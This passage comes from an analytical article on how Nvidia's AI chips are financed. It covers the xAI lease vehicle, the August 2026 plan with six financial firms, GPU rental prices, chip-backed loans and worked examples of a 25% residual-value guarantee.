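| Nvidia's own leases that had not yet begun | $7.5 billion | $32.4 billion |

Part of the growth in Nvidia's shareholdings in the table came from rising share prices, and the October figure for promised investments included $5 billion for Intel. Nvidia planned to use most of the leased space for research. The ratio of investment to revenue is only a rough guide to circularity because it leaves out chips that companies buy with loans that Nvidia's backing helped them get.

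Nvidia has also loosened its payment terms since the memo. By July 2026 it was giving some customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. It limited this to customers with investment-grade credit ratings, so the terms have little in common with Lucent's loans to new carriers.

Burry's claim that suppliers funded almost all the customers was too strong. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the April 2026 quarter, and they can pay without Nvidia's help. But some of them buy chips to serve AI developers that Nvidia has financed. Nvidia reported that a meaningful amount of its revenue came through cloud companies from one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself.

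Kress's claim that cloud providers had sold out is good evidence of demand at the time, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia needed to help customers pay. Nvidia partly explained this in its November 2025 filing, where it warned that less wealthy customers could struggle to finance large projects and that a shortage of capital could reduce its future revenue. Some of the sales Nvidia was counting on therefore depended on customers finding finance, though not necessarily from Nvidia.

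### How Apollo and Valor financed xAI's chips

The investment firm Valor Equity Partners found a way for xAI to use billions of dollars' worth of chips without buying them. It set up a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure, and Apollo (2026), a large asset manager, announced in January that it had led a loan to support the fund's purchase. State Street describes the structure, which works as follows:

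1. Valor and its investors put in $1.9 billion. Nvidia joined as an "anchor limited partner", meaning a major investor that normally has no role in managing the fund.
2. Funds that Apollo manages led a $3.5 billion loan to a special-purpose entity, with a first claim on its assets.
3. The entity used the combined $5.4 billion to buy computing equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips.
4. It leased the equipment to xAI for five years on "triple net" terms, under which the tenant pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes as well as rent.
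5. The entity pays the lenders out of the rent. Valor's investors receive what is left, along with any money from reselling or re-leasing the chips at the end.

The lenders put up 65% of the purchase price. If xAI had stopped paying on the first day, the lenders could have recovered their money as long as the chips sold for at least 65% of that price. The resale price they need falls as rent repays the loan. Valor's investors, including Nvidia, would take the first loss.

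Fintool, a financial research site, notes that Nvidia was both an investor in the vehicle and the seller of its chips. Nvidia risked little to gain the sale. Even if it had supplied all $1.9 billion of the equity and lost it, the profit on about $2.5 billion of chips at a 75% margin would have roughly covered the loss. Nvidia was one of several investors, so its actual stake was smaller. As in the $10 example, this calculation assumes that no other customer was waiting for the same chips.

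At least 65% of the vehicle's money came from outside lenders, who had no chips to sell. But the arrangement could still be partly circular, because Nvidia helped to fund the vehicle that bought the chips and also owned shares in the tenant, so some of the rent could come from Nvidia's own money.

Apollo was soon close to making a second loan, of about $3.4 billion, to a vehicle that would buy more Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, according to Private Equity Wire's *Apollo and xAI close to $3.4bn financing for AI chip capacity*, which cited the technology news site The Information. That would bring Apollo's lending for xAI's chips to about $6.9 billion. State Street dates the first loan, of $3.5 billion, to February 2026 instead of January, and adds that SpaceX guaranteed the lease after buying xAI.

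The August plan uses the same basic method: outside money pays for chips that an AI company uses under contract. Apollo is also one of the plan's six financial firms. Nvidia says it is moving from financing data centres "project by project" to "repeatable platforms" with many kinds of customer. Raising $500 billion would take more than 90 purchases the size of Valor's. Few tenants could offer lenders a guarantee from a company like SpaceX. Without one, lenders would depend more on what the chips would be worth if the tenant failed.

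## The August 2026 announcement and how the money would move

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Such memorandums record what the parties intend to do but usually do not oblige them to do it. Goldman Sachs is a bank, and the other five firms mainly invest money for insurers, pension funds and other clients.

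*Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had approached only these six firms and that none had refused. KKR had been talking to Nvidia for more than a year, but Waldemar Szlezak, KKR's head of digital infrastructure, told Axios that this version of the plan had gathered pace only in the previous month or so.

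### What the firms agreed to

In their joint press release (Apollo, 2026), the companies said they aimed to mobilise more than $500 billion of third-party capital "over time". The partnerships still depended on final agreements, and Nvidia repeated that condition in its quarterly results on 26 August. According to Apollo's law firm, Paul, Weiss, Apollo's platform belongs to one of six partnerships, so the money would be held in several separate pools.

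Nvidia says the $500 billion is not revenue, a single fund or a commitment to one customer. But whatever the platforms spend on Nvidia's equipment will become revenue. Huang told CNBC (2026) that each gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including land, power and buildings. At that price, $500 billion would pay for about 8 to 10 gigawatts. New Street Research's 2025 estimate for the OpenAI deal implied that about $35 billion per gigawatt would go to Nvidia. If that is still roughly right, Nvidia would sell $290 billion to $350 billion of equipment if the platforms paid for whole data centres, and more if they paid only for chips.

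The companies did not say how much each firm would raise, what interest customers would pay, when the money would arrive or which projects would come first. They promised only "attractive rates". An equal split would be about $83 billion per firm, or 8% of the $1.05 trillion Apollo manages. Most of that money is already in other investments, so Apollo can't simply redirect it. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, told CNBC that his firm had "some capital now" and would raise "quite a bit more".

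*Nvidia taps Wall Street* called the $500 billion a commitment in its headline. The Next Web's *Six finance giants back Nvidia’s $500bn plan to fund the AI buildout* more accurately called it a potential total, and warned that such memorandums can shrink or stall before anyone signs a contract. Nvidia's own letter of intent with OpenAI had already shrunk from $100 billion to $30 billion. In mid-November, The Wall Street Journal reported that the promised wave of money had not materialised.

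CNBC's Becky Quick asked Huang whether Nvidia was bringing in outsiders because it could not pledge its own balance sheet to everything. Huang said no, it was because computing systems had become productive assets that people could invest in. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) instead interpreted the plan as a sign that Nvidia would finance only so much of the AI boom alone. Semafor's explanation seems at least partly right. Quick put Nvidia's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in the business, at $200 billion. If that is a yearly figure, Nvidia would need two and a half years of it to provide $500 billion itself.

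### How a deal would work

Nvidia says the plan is for AI developers, businesses and neoclouds that need computing capacity but cannot yet borrow enough, or cheaply enough, to build quickly. One of the six firms would assess a customer's project and then send Nvidia what Axios calls an allocation request. Axios does not explain what Nvidia would allocate. It could be chips, which are scarce, or Nvidia's optional support for up to 25% of a deal. In either case, a project might need approval from Nvidia as well as from the financing firm.

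The firm would also decide where to find the money. Axios expects many of the firms to divide the deals among their business units, with some using their credit funds and others their insurance subsidiaries.

Most of the money would be debt. A person familiar with the plan told Brush and colleagues that some of it would be bonds issued by special-purpose entities and some would be private offerings, sold directly to a limited group of investors. An entity might borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time and lease computing capacity to Nvidia's customers. The first deals were to reach the market within months.

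At $20 billion a deal, 25 deals would use up the $500 billion. Few companies could rent that much equipment, and executives told Brush and colleagues that the plan would focus on Nvidia's largest customers, although Nvidia promises a "diverse customer base". One entity could spread its risk by leasing to several tenants, but the platforms would probably still have far fewer borrowers than a car lender like GMAC.

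The companies have not published terms for any deal, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an entity borrows $8 billion at 8% interest and raises $2 billion from shareholders. It pays Nvidia $10 billion for chips, then leases them to an AI developer for five years at $2.4 billion a year. Repaying the loan in equal yearly instalments takes $2.0 billion a year, and the shareholders receive the rest.

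| Party | At the start | Each year for five years | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Receives $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lenders | Pay $8 billion | Receive $2.0 billion | Nothing |
| Shareholders | Pay $2 billion | Receive $0.4 billion | Keep the used chips |
| AI developer | Nothing | Pays $2.4 billion | Returns the chips |

Nvidia is paid in full on the first day, while the lenders wait five years to be fully repaid. The shareholders profit only if someone buys or rents the used chips; otherwise they break even. If the developer stops paying after two years, the entity still owes the lenders $5.2 billion. To recover that, they must find another tenant or sell the chips for about half their purchase price.

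Cutting the interest rate from 8% to 7% would lower the developer's loan payments by about $50 million a year, or 2% of the rent.

Szlezak told CNBC that financiers could divide the risk and sell each part to investors who wanted it. The entity might split its $8 billion loan into a $6 billion senior part, which it repays first, and a $2 billion junior part, which pays more interest. If it could repay only $7 billion, the senior lenders would get all their money back and the junior lenders would lose half of theirs. Splitting the loan lets a cautious insurer and a risk-taking fund lend to the same project, but it does not reduce the total loss.

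The computing equipment would be the lenders' collateral. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, told CNBC that investors had held back because they wanted to limit their exposure to any one technology company. Gray thinks they will lend more once they also consider the value of the chips, as a bank does with a house. An insurer that already held as much Microsoft debt as it wanted could then buy debt secured on chips that Microsoft rents. But Microsoft's rent would still repay that debt, so the insurer would be less exposed to Microsoft only if the chips could be rented to another tenant at a good price.

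Nvidia would specify the design of the systems so that another company could replace a tenant and run them. Huang told CNBC that there "will always be a customer for that computing platform". That may be true at some price, but lenders need a customer who will pay enough to cover the debt. Semafor noted that the arrangement would also tie a lot of capital to Nvidia and keep it away from competitors. A lender that wanted the protection of a standard Nvidia system could not let the customer choose Google's chips.

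### Who would sell the debt and who would buy it

Goldman Sachs has a different role from the other five firms. It hopes to be lead bookrunner on the public bond sales, according to Brush and colleagues. A lead bookrunner collects investors' orders, helps set the price and decides how many bonds each investor gets. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, said in the press release that the firm would have "investment and distribution roles" and wanted to create a market for credit backed by Nvidia's computing systems.

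A bookrunner earns its fee when the bonds sell, whether or not the entity later repays them. Goldman would still have reasons to be careful, since investors who lost money would be less willing to buy from it again. Goldman also plans to distribute some of the debt through its asset-management business, which oversees more than $4 trillion, so it would both arrange the debt and advise some of its buyers.

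The companies did not name the final investors, whom Axios presumed to be mainly insurers and pension funds. Roytburg explains that these institutions owe money decades into the future and want investments that pay out over a similar period. A data-centre building might suit them, but a five-year chip lease like xAI's is a worse match because it would return their money much sooner, and they would have to reinvest it, perhaps at a lower rate.

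Apollo and KKR own insurers that sell retirement products, and they could place some of the debt with those insurers. They would then have more to lose from a bad loan, but the same group would be arranging the debt and deciding that its insurer should buy it.

### How independent the financiers are

Nvidia's answer to the charge of circular financing depends on the six firms judging each project independently. The firms can lend elsewhere. Apollo and Blackstone, for example, had recently arranged a similar deal for Broadcom, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips. Quick put that deal at $35 billion. Jim Zelter, Apollo's president, called Nvidia's plan "another example" of the same approach.

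But most of the firms already had business ties to Nvidia or money in projects that use its chips.

| Firm | Existing tie or interest |
|---|---|
| Apollo | Led the loan that paid for xAI's chips, in a deal where Nvidia was also an investor |
| BlackRock | Helped found the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which Nvidia supports |
| Blackstone | Has invested heavily in companies that work with Nvidia |
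| Brookfield | Was already financing a computing project in South Korea with Nvidia |
| Goldman Sachs | Expects to earn fees from selling the debt |
| KKR | Set up Helix Digital Infrastructure, in which Nvidia is a founding investor |

BlackRock formed the AI Infrastructure Partnership about two years earlier with Microsoft, the Emirati investment company MGX and others, to pay for data centres. The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* named Global Infrastructure Partners as the part of BlackRock involved in the new plan.

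The KKR tie is closer because Nvidia has invested in Helix. Szlezak described Helix as covering everything from power generation to the finished output of AI models. If Helix bought chips through KKR's new platform, Nvidia would be selling to a company it partly owned, and some of Helix's money would have come from Nvidia.

Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, described a deal from the week before the announcement in which Nvidia was putting up $1 billion and Brookfield $9 billion for computing capacity in South Korea that the internet company Naver would use. Flatt wanted to repeat that arrangement "all across the world". Yet Huang had told Quick minutes earlier that the new plan would use only third-party money. Both statements can be true if Nvidia's contributions come on top of the $500 billion. If Nvidia added $1 for every $9 from outsiders, as in South Korea, it would put in about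 $56 billion. Neither company said the platforms would use that ratio.

Huang said Nvidia had the option to backstop up to $125 billion, according to *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (Babu and Binnie, 2026). Quick's statement on air that Nvidia was not backstopping the money "in any way, shape, or form" was therefore too strong.

The firms' other investments could affect their judgement more than these direct ties do. KKR and Brookfield finance data centres as well as the chips inside them. If they refuse to finance a tenant's chips, their own building may stand empty. A firm might also worry that Nvidia would send it fewer deals if it turned down too many of Nvidia's customers.

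The firms have less of a conflict of interest than Lucent did, because none of them gets paid for selling chips, but more than a lender whose only connection to the project is the loan. The more of each loan they keep, the more we can learn about the borrower from their approval. The companies have not said how much they would keep.

### How much of the money is new

Executives told Brush and colleagues that many deals already in progress would count towards the $500 billion. The press release gave no start date or rule for what qualifies, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the total would be additional. Quick asked Fink whether BlackRock would have invested this money in AI anyway. Fink said BlackRock had some of the capital and would raise more, which did not settle the question.

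The plan has no deadline, so its effect on annual spending depends on how quickly the money goes out. Axios reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend roughly $800 billion combined in 2026. If all the money were new, the plan would add $100 billion a year over five years, about an eighth of that total, or $50 billion a year over ten, about a sixteenth.

A loan that a firm would have made anyway does not increase Nvidia's sales. A loan that shifts a purchase from Broadcom's chips to Nvidia's helps Nvidia but does not increase total spending on AI. Total spending rises only if a customer gets money it could not otherwise have raised. Some of those customers will be risky, since lenders often have good reasons for refusing a loan. A less worrying possibility, based on Gray's argument about exposure limits, is that investors have been turning away sound borrowers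 only because they already hold enough of those borrowers' debt. The companies have not published enough to tell which kind of borrower the platforms would mainly serve.

Even new money might not lead to more chips straight away. Flatt said the problem was not too much financing, because "we can't build it fast enough". If Flatt is right, Nvidia could sell everything it makes without the plan, and the loans would mostly change who gets the chips, for example by helping a neocloud outbid a richer company. The plan would matter more to Nvidia's sales later, if supply caught up and the richest customers cut back. More of those sales would then depend on whether lenders kept lending.

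## What Nvidia's chips are worth as security for a loan

If a tenant fails, the amount lenders recover from its chips depends on how much other users will then pay for them. Lenders who expect to recover little will finance only customers they already trust, who need Nvidia's plan least.

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia argues that its chips are good collateral because every major cloud company already runs them and many other organisations could use them. Nvidia also keeps improving CUDA, the software that programmers use to run work on its chips, so machines can do more after they are installed. The company is confident enough to consider covering part of any loss in the chips' value.

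Nvidia's best example is the A100, which it launched in 2020. Customers still rent A100s, and some have signed up for several more years, which could extend the chip's working life to nearly a decade. *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), by Barkr, a firm that sells collateral valuations to lenders, gives some support for this. It put the price of a used A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and noted that Microsoft's cloud had kept the older V100 in service for about seven and a half years.

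The argument that software updates protect the lender is weaker. An update that makes every Nvidia chip 20% faster leaves old chips as far behind new ones as before. Such an update protects the lender only if it improves old chips more than new ones, or if cheaper computing creates enough extra demand to keep both in use.

### Rental prices since 2024

Most of Nvidia's price evidence is about the H100, the chip that followed the A100. The hourly price of a one-year rental rose 38%, from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia also reports that the median on-demand price, for customers without a long commitment, rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 by June.

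The one-year figures match an index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and other market participants each month and checks their answers against transactions. Most chips are rented on contracts of six months or more, so the index is better evidence than advertised prices. But SemiAnalysis also advises lenders and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from a busy market.

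Nvidia started from the October 2025 price, which SemiAnalysis describes as a low, and so left out a long fall. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, says that SemiAnalysis' measure of short-term H100 rents fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Rents would have to rise about 130% from there to return to their late 2023 level.

The table combines several measures, so small differences between its rows mean little.

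| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About $8.00 | Peak rate, from Barkr |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| Late May 2026 | $2.64 | Silicon Data index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of neocloud transactions |
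| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price |

The 2024 and 2025 figures are from Silicon Data, a price-data company, and appear in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). The May figure comes from a guide to the company's indices, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, which notes that a competing index reached almost the same price that month after jumping to about $3.20 and dropping back. A lender using the competing index would have seen its collateral's earnings fall by 18%, while one using Silicon Data's would have seen them rise gently.

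Rental prices kept rising after Nvidia made its case in August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that advertised H100 prices were higher still in October, with a median of $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in November, compared with the $5.30 to $7.05 Nvidia had quoted in August.

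Nvidia is right that rents have recovered strongly, though in November the H100 still rented for 63% less than at its peak. Contract renewals support Nvidia's case better than the rental indices do. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and that some renewals ran to 2028.

SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery to demand for AI agents, coding tools and video generation, and to a memory shortage that made new servers expensive. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that old chips would rent for much less if the coding tools Claude Code and Codex did not exist. It leaves open whether equally valuable uses will keep appearing, which a lender making a four-year loan has to guess.

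### From a rental price to a loan

If customers rent an H100 for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, it earns about $16,500 a year at $2.35 an hour, or $11,900 at $1.70. The owner must pay for electricity, space, repairs and staff out of this before repaying any debt.

*Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, from the finance newsletter lesbarclays, gives a price of $35,000 to $40,000 for a new chip, a typical loan term of two to four years, and an interest rate of roughly 7.5% to 12%. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates the size and cost of the H100 fleet behind CoreWeave's first large loan. Its figures imply a similar price per chip with the server included.

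Banks considering loans that Nvidia supports also want the project's cash to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). That usually lets them lend 70% to 80% of the equipment's value.

The next table assumes a $40,000 chip, a four-year loan at 9% with equal yearly payments, the 1.3 cushion, and an illustrative $4,000 a year in running costs.

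| Rent per hour | Yearly rent at 80% use | Left after running costs | Largest loan | Share of chip price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $11,900 | $7,900 | $19,700 | 49% |
| $2.35 | $16,500 | $12,500 | $31,100 | 78% |
| $2.95 | $20,700 | $16,700 | $41,600 | 104% |

The 38% rise in rent that Nvidia cites increases the possible loan by 58%, because running costs stay the same. That raises the loan from about half the chip's price to the 70% to 80% that lenders normally provide. A fall in rent likewise reduces the possible loan by a larger percentage. The $31,100 loan requires payments of about $9,600 a year, which the chip can cover only while it rents for at least $1.94 an hour. One-year H100 contracts cost less than that in October 2025.

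The table also assumes that rent stays constant for four years, but customers evidently don't expect that. Nishball and colleagues put the rent for a newer chip, the GB300, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract but about $4.00 on a six-year contract. If the first year is worth $6.75, the other five must average about $3.45. Part of that gap may be a discount for commitment, but a large part is probably because customers expect rents to fall. If the H100's rent started at $2.35 and fell by 25% a year, it would no longer cover the loan payments in the second year.

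A long contract solves this problem by fixing the rent. The lender then depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying, and on the chip's market value only if the tenant defaults.

### New chips and the dispute over useful life

KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* distinguishes between how long a chip works and how long it is worth renting. Barkr reports that Nvidia's B200 is roughly twice as fast as the H100 at training AI models. If B200s were plentiful, few customers would pay more than half the B200's rental price for an H100. The next generation, Vera Rubin, is meant to cut the cost of running AI models to a tenth of its predecessor's, according to the newsletter coai.

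The price of an old chip also depends on how many new ones are available. Tunguz found that in November 2025, when there was plenty of supply, the B200 rented for only $0.28 an hour more than the older H200. By April 2026 the gap had grown to $1.80. Tunguz thinks this shows that old chips lose value when new AI models need newer designs.

Cheaper computing can also increase demand. a16z's *Charts of the Week* reported that the price of AI output fell from about 90 to 50 cents per million tokens (the units of text that models process) during 2026, while use roughly doubled. The newsletter presents this as good news for older chips, but by those figures total spending, which is what covers the rent on the chips, rose only about 11%.

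Companies that own chips spread the purchase price over the years they expect to use them, recording a part of it each year as an expense called depreciation. For a $40,000 chip, that expense is about $6,700 a year over six years but about $13,300 over three, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit. Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028, according to coai.

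Companies disagree about how long chips last. Barkr reports that Microsoft and Google assume six years. Amazon did too, but in 2025 it cut the figure to five for some of its servers, which reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months. Wing VC found that CoreWeave depreciates its hardware over six years, while Nebius, another neocloud, depreciates the same kind of hardware over four.

In November 2025, Kress said customers were fully using older chips, referring to six-year-old A100s, and Blockworks' *Friday charts* took this as a reply to Burry. Her remark is good evidence that old chips remain useful, but not that they could support much debt. A chip that costs $4,000 a year to run and is in use 80% of the time breaks even at $0.57 an hour. At $0.60 an hour, its owner would keep it running, but only about $200 a year would be left to pay lenders.

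A lender repaid over four years needs the chip's resale price to stay above the remaining debt, even if the chip doesn't last six years. Feeley argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay their loans. But Barkr estimates that a chip loses 30% to 40% of its list price in the first year and then holds its value for two to four years. On Barkr's figures, a $40,000 chip would be worth $24,000 to $28,000 after a year, when the borrower in the example would still owe $24,300. The lender would then have little or no margin, but would become safer each year as the borrower repaid the loan. If prices keep falling as Feeley argues, the lender might never be safe.

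### Selling or moving a cluster

The prices of used chips are uncertain because few sales are public. Wing VC cites a dataset that recorded sales of 10,911 used data-centre chips for $26.3 million over three years, or about $2,400 each. Most of them must have been much cheaper than H100s, which Barkr says sell for $25,000 to $30,000, so the dataset provides little information about the chips that lenders are now financing. It also covers far fewer chips than a single $20 billion entity under Nvidia's plan would own, which is about 500,000 at $40,000 each.

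The price also depends on whether the buyer takes over a working cluster. Wing VC cites estimates that hardware two to three years old is worth 50% to 70% of its original price if it stays running in place, but plausibly 30% to 50% if a distressed seller has to remove it. For a $40,000 chip, that is $20,000 to $28,000 in place and $12,000 to $20,000 removed. The borrower in the example would owe about $16,900 after two years, so the lender would recover the full balance from a working cluster but might lose money on one it had to dismantle.

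Moving the machines adds further cost, because the racks and network were designed for one building and the new owner needs another with enough power and cooling. BCLP therefore argues that lenders should treat the power supply, network, software rights and operator as part of the asset. Although scarce power hurts lenders who lose access to the building, it helps those who can keep the chips there, because a new tenant may accept older chips to get a site that already has electricity.

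A cluster needs skilled staff even if it isn't moved. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI whose lenders can take over the company's 200,000-chip cluster after a default and rent it out. Chips in large clusters fail at a rate of about 9% a year, and McNulty doubts that lenders would want to run a cluster if the people who understood it had left.

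SpaceX is leasing $43 billion of Nvidia chips. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reported that creditors worried the company might launch some of them into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

### When many borrowers fail together

The reason for a default affects what the chips are worth afterwards. If an AI developer fails because a competitor has a better model, the competitor probably needs more computing power and may rent the failed company's chips. But if developers fail because spending on AI falls, the chips lose value just as the loans default, which is known as wrong-way risk. Aircraft and trucks carry this risk too, but chips have a narrower set of users.

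If such a fall took the H100's rent back to $1.70 an hour and left the chips in use only 60% of the time, each would earn about $8,900 a year. After running costs, $4,900 would be left, roughly half the $9,600 loan payment. Lenders who sold the chips instead would compete for a small number of buyers, and every forced sale would lower the value of the other lenders' collateral.

Nvidia argues that many customers can use its chips, which should reassure lenders worried about one tenant failing. It is less reassuring if demand falls generally, because most of those customers could need less computing at the same time. Wing VC similarly argues that customers, neoclouds, banks, insurers and Nvidia each bear part of the financing risk, but all depend on demand for AI continuing to grow.

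### How chip-backed loans have performed

Lenders have become much more willing to accept chips as security. According to Wing VC, CoreWeave paid a reported 11% to 14% on its $2.3 billion loan in August 2023. In March 2026 it borrowed up to $8.5 billion at about 5.9%, and called this the first investment-grade loan of its kind. Agencies give investment-grade ratings to relatively safe debt, and many insurers can buy little else.

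| Loan in 2026 | Amount | Moody's rating | Interest | Customers behind the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | A3 | Benchmark + 2.25 points | Meta |
| CoreWeave, May | $3.1 billion | Ba2 | Benchmark + 4.5 points | Two below investment grade |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Ba2 | Benchmark + 5.5 points | Several, on contracts of about three years |
| Lambda, August | $0.9 billion | Baa2 | Benchmark + 3 points | Investment grade |
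| Lambda, October | $1.0 billion | Baa1 | 6.78% fixed | Two, both investment grade |

Baa3 is the lowest investment-grade rating, so the two loans rated Ba2 are just below investment grade. The benchmark is SOFR, an overnight interest rate for dollar loans. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified Meta as the customer behind the March loan. Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) described Lambda's October loan.

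The chips were broadly similar across the CoreWeave loans, so the differences in price mainly reflect the customers and their contracts. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that lenders on an older loan would advance 90% on one class of customer contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% on another, reportedly OpenAI's. Wing VC searched the agreement for CoreWeave's August loan and found no mention of an appraisal, a residual value or a loan-to-value ratio. The good ratings are therefore evidence that Meta will pay its bills, not that used chips hold their value.

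The August loan did expose lenders to the risk of re-renting the chips, because it lasts about five years and the customers' contracts average three. If the customers leave, CoreWeave must find others to pay for the last two years. The banks first marketed the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), but CoreWeave ended up paying 5.5. Investors were thus willing to take some of that risk at a higher interest rate.

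CoreWeave's ordinary bonds fell to distressed levels in mid-October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reported a further drop the following week. H100 rents were rising at the time, but that did not reassure people who had lent to the company as a whole.

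Lenders with a claim on particular chips are better protected than those bondholders. The cash from each project repays that project's loan before any reaches the parent company, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Demand for such loans was still strong in early December, when investors placed more than $8 billion of orders for a $4.3 billion loan tied to another Meta contract (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026). But CoreWeave had told investors to expect a yield of 7% to 7.5%, well above the 5.9% it paid in March on a loan also tied to a Meta contract.

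There is no well-known case of a lender repossessing a large AI cluster, although private lenders don't have to announce repossessions. According to the Compute Law Blog, no court has decided whether an AI data centre's special-purpose entity would stay separate if its parent went bankrupt. If a court merged the two, the entity's lenders could lose their first claim on the chips and have to share them with the parent's creditors.

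Wing VC expects the contracts that customers signed in 2023 and 2024 to start expiring in 2027. The renewal prices will show what three- and four-year-old chips can earn, so lenders may learn more from them than from defaults.

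## What a 25% residual-value guarantee does, worked through

Lenders who are unsure how much used chips will sell for have few ways to protect themselves. An airline can fix the price of next year's fuel by buying derivatives, but SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* points out that computing time has no active derivatives market and old chips have no good reference price. Most banks therefore still want a highly rated customer or a guarantor, and Nvidia has offered to be a guarantor, within limits.

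### What Nvidia has offered

Nvidia says it may "in some cases" provide residual-value support for up to 25% of an "opportunity", and will decide project by project. Its July quarterly report describes the support as optional and limited to a portion of specific projects, so a lender can't count on it until Nvidia signs a contract.

Nvidia has not published what would trigger a payment, who would bear the first losses or what the 25% is a percentage of. The base used for the 25% could change the size of the guarantee a lot. In a hypothetical $10 billion project that includes $6 billion of Nvidia's chips, the owner, a special-purpose entity, borrows $8 billion and still owes $3 billion when the customer's five-year lease ends.

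| If the 25% applies to | The most Nvidia could pay |
|---|---|
| The whole project ($10 billion) | $2.5 billion |
| The original loan ($8 billion) | $2.0 billion |
| The chips ($6 billion) | $1.5 billion |
| The debt left when the lease ends ($3 billion) | $0.75 billion |

Huang's figure of $125 billion is 25% of the $500 billion target, which suggests that the 25% applies to all the outside money in a project. Nvidia's exposure would reach that ceiling only if the six firms raised the full $500 billion and Nvidia gave every project the maximum support. If they raised $300 billion and Nvidia supported half of it at an average of 15%, its maximum exposure would be $22.5 billion. It would lose that much only if the chips in all the supported projects became nearly worthless.

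Nvidia may also have become more cautious. Huang left in November 2026, and Kress, now interim chief executive, promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026). She told analysts Nvidia was looking closely at which companies to help with financing, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported.

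### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia agrees to cover any shortfall at the end of the lease in the invented project, up to 25% of the project's cost. The debt left at that point (B) is $3 billion and Nvidia's cap (G) is $2.5 billion. The chips are the only thing the lenders can sell, and they sell for V. Then:

- Nvidia pays min(G, max(0, B − V)).
- The lenders lose max(0, B − V − G).

The shortfall is the debt minus the sale price, or zero if the chips sell for more than the debt. Nvidia pays the shortfall or its cap, whichever is smaller, and the lenders lose any shortfall beyond that.

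| Chips sell for | Shortfall | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| $0.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Nothing | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The guarantee lowers the resale price the lenders need from half the chips' original price to 8%. A 25% guarantee can cover up to 83% of the remaining debt because the customer's rent has already paid off the rest of the original debt.

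The guarantee also removes the lenders' reason to hold out for a better offer, because they recover everything at any price above $0.5 billion. Nvidia still benefits from a higher price, since every extra dollar reduces its bill by a dollar until the price reaches $3 billion. Nvidia would therefore want some control over the sale, and it negotiated such control in its guarantee of OpenAI's leases in Ohio.

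The contract would also have to define V. If it used an appraisal instead of a sale price, a $1 billion difference between two appraisals could change what Nvidia owed by $1 billion.

### How other terms would change the result

Suppose the chips sell for $1 billion, leaving a $2 billion shortfall. Nvidia could describe any of these four contracts as residual-value support of up to 25%.

| Nvidia's promise | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
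|---|---|---|
| To cover the shortfall, up to 25% of the project's cost | $2.0 billion | Nothing |
| That the chips will be worth at least 25% of the project's cost | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| To cover the shortfall, up to 25% of the remaining debt | $0.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
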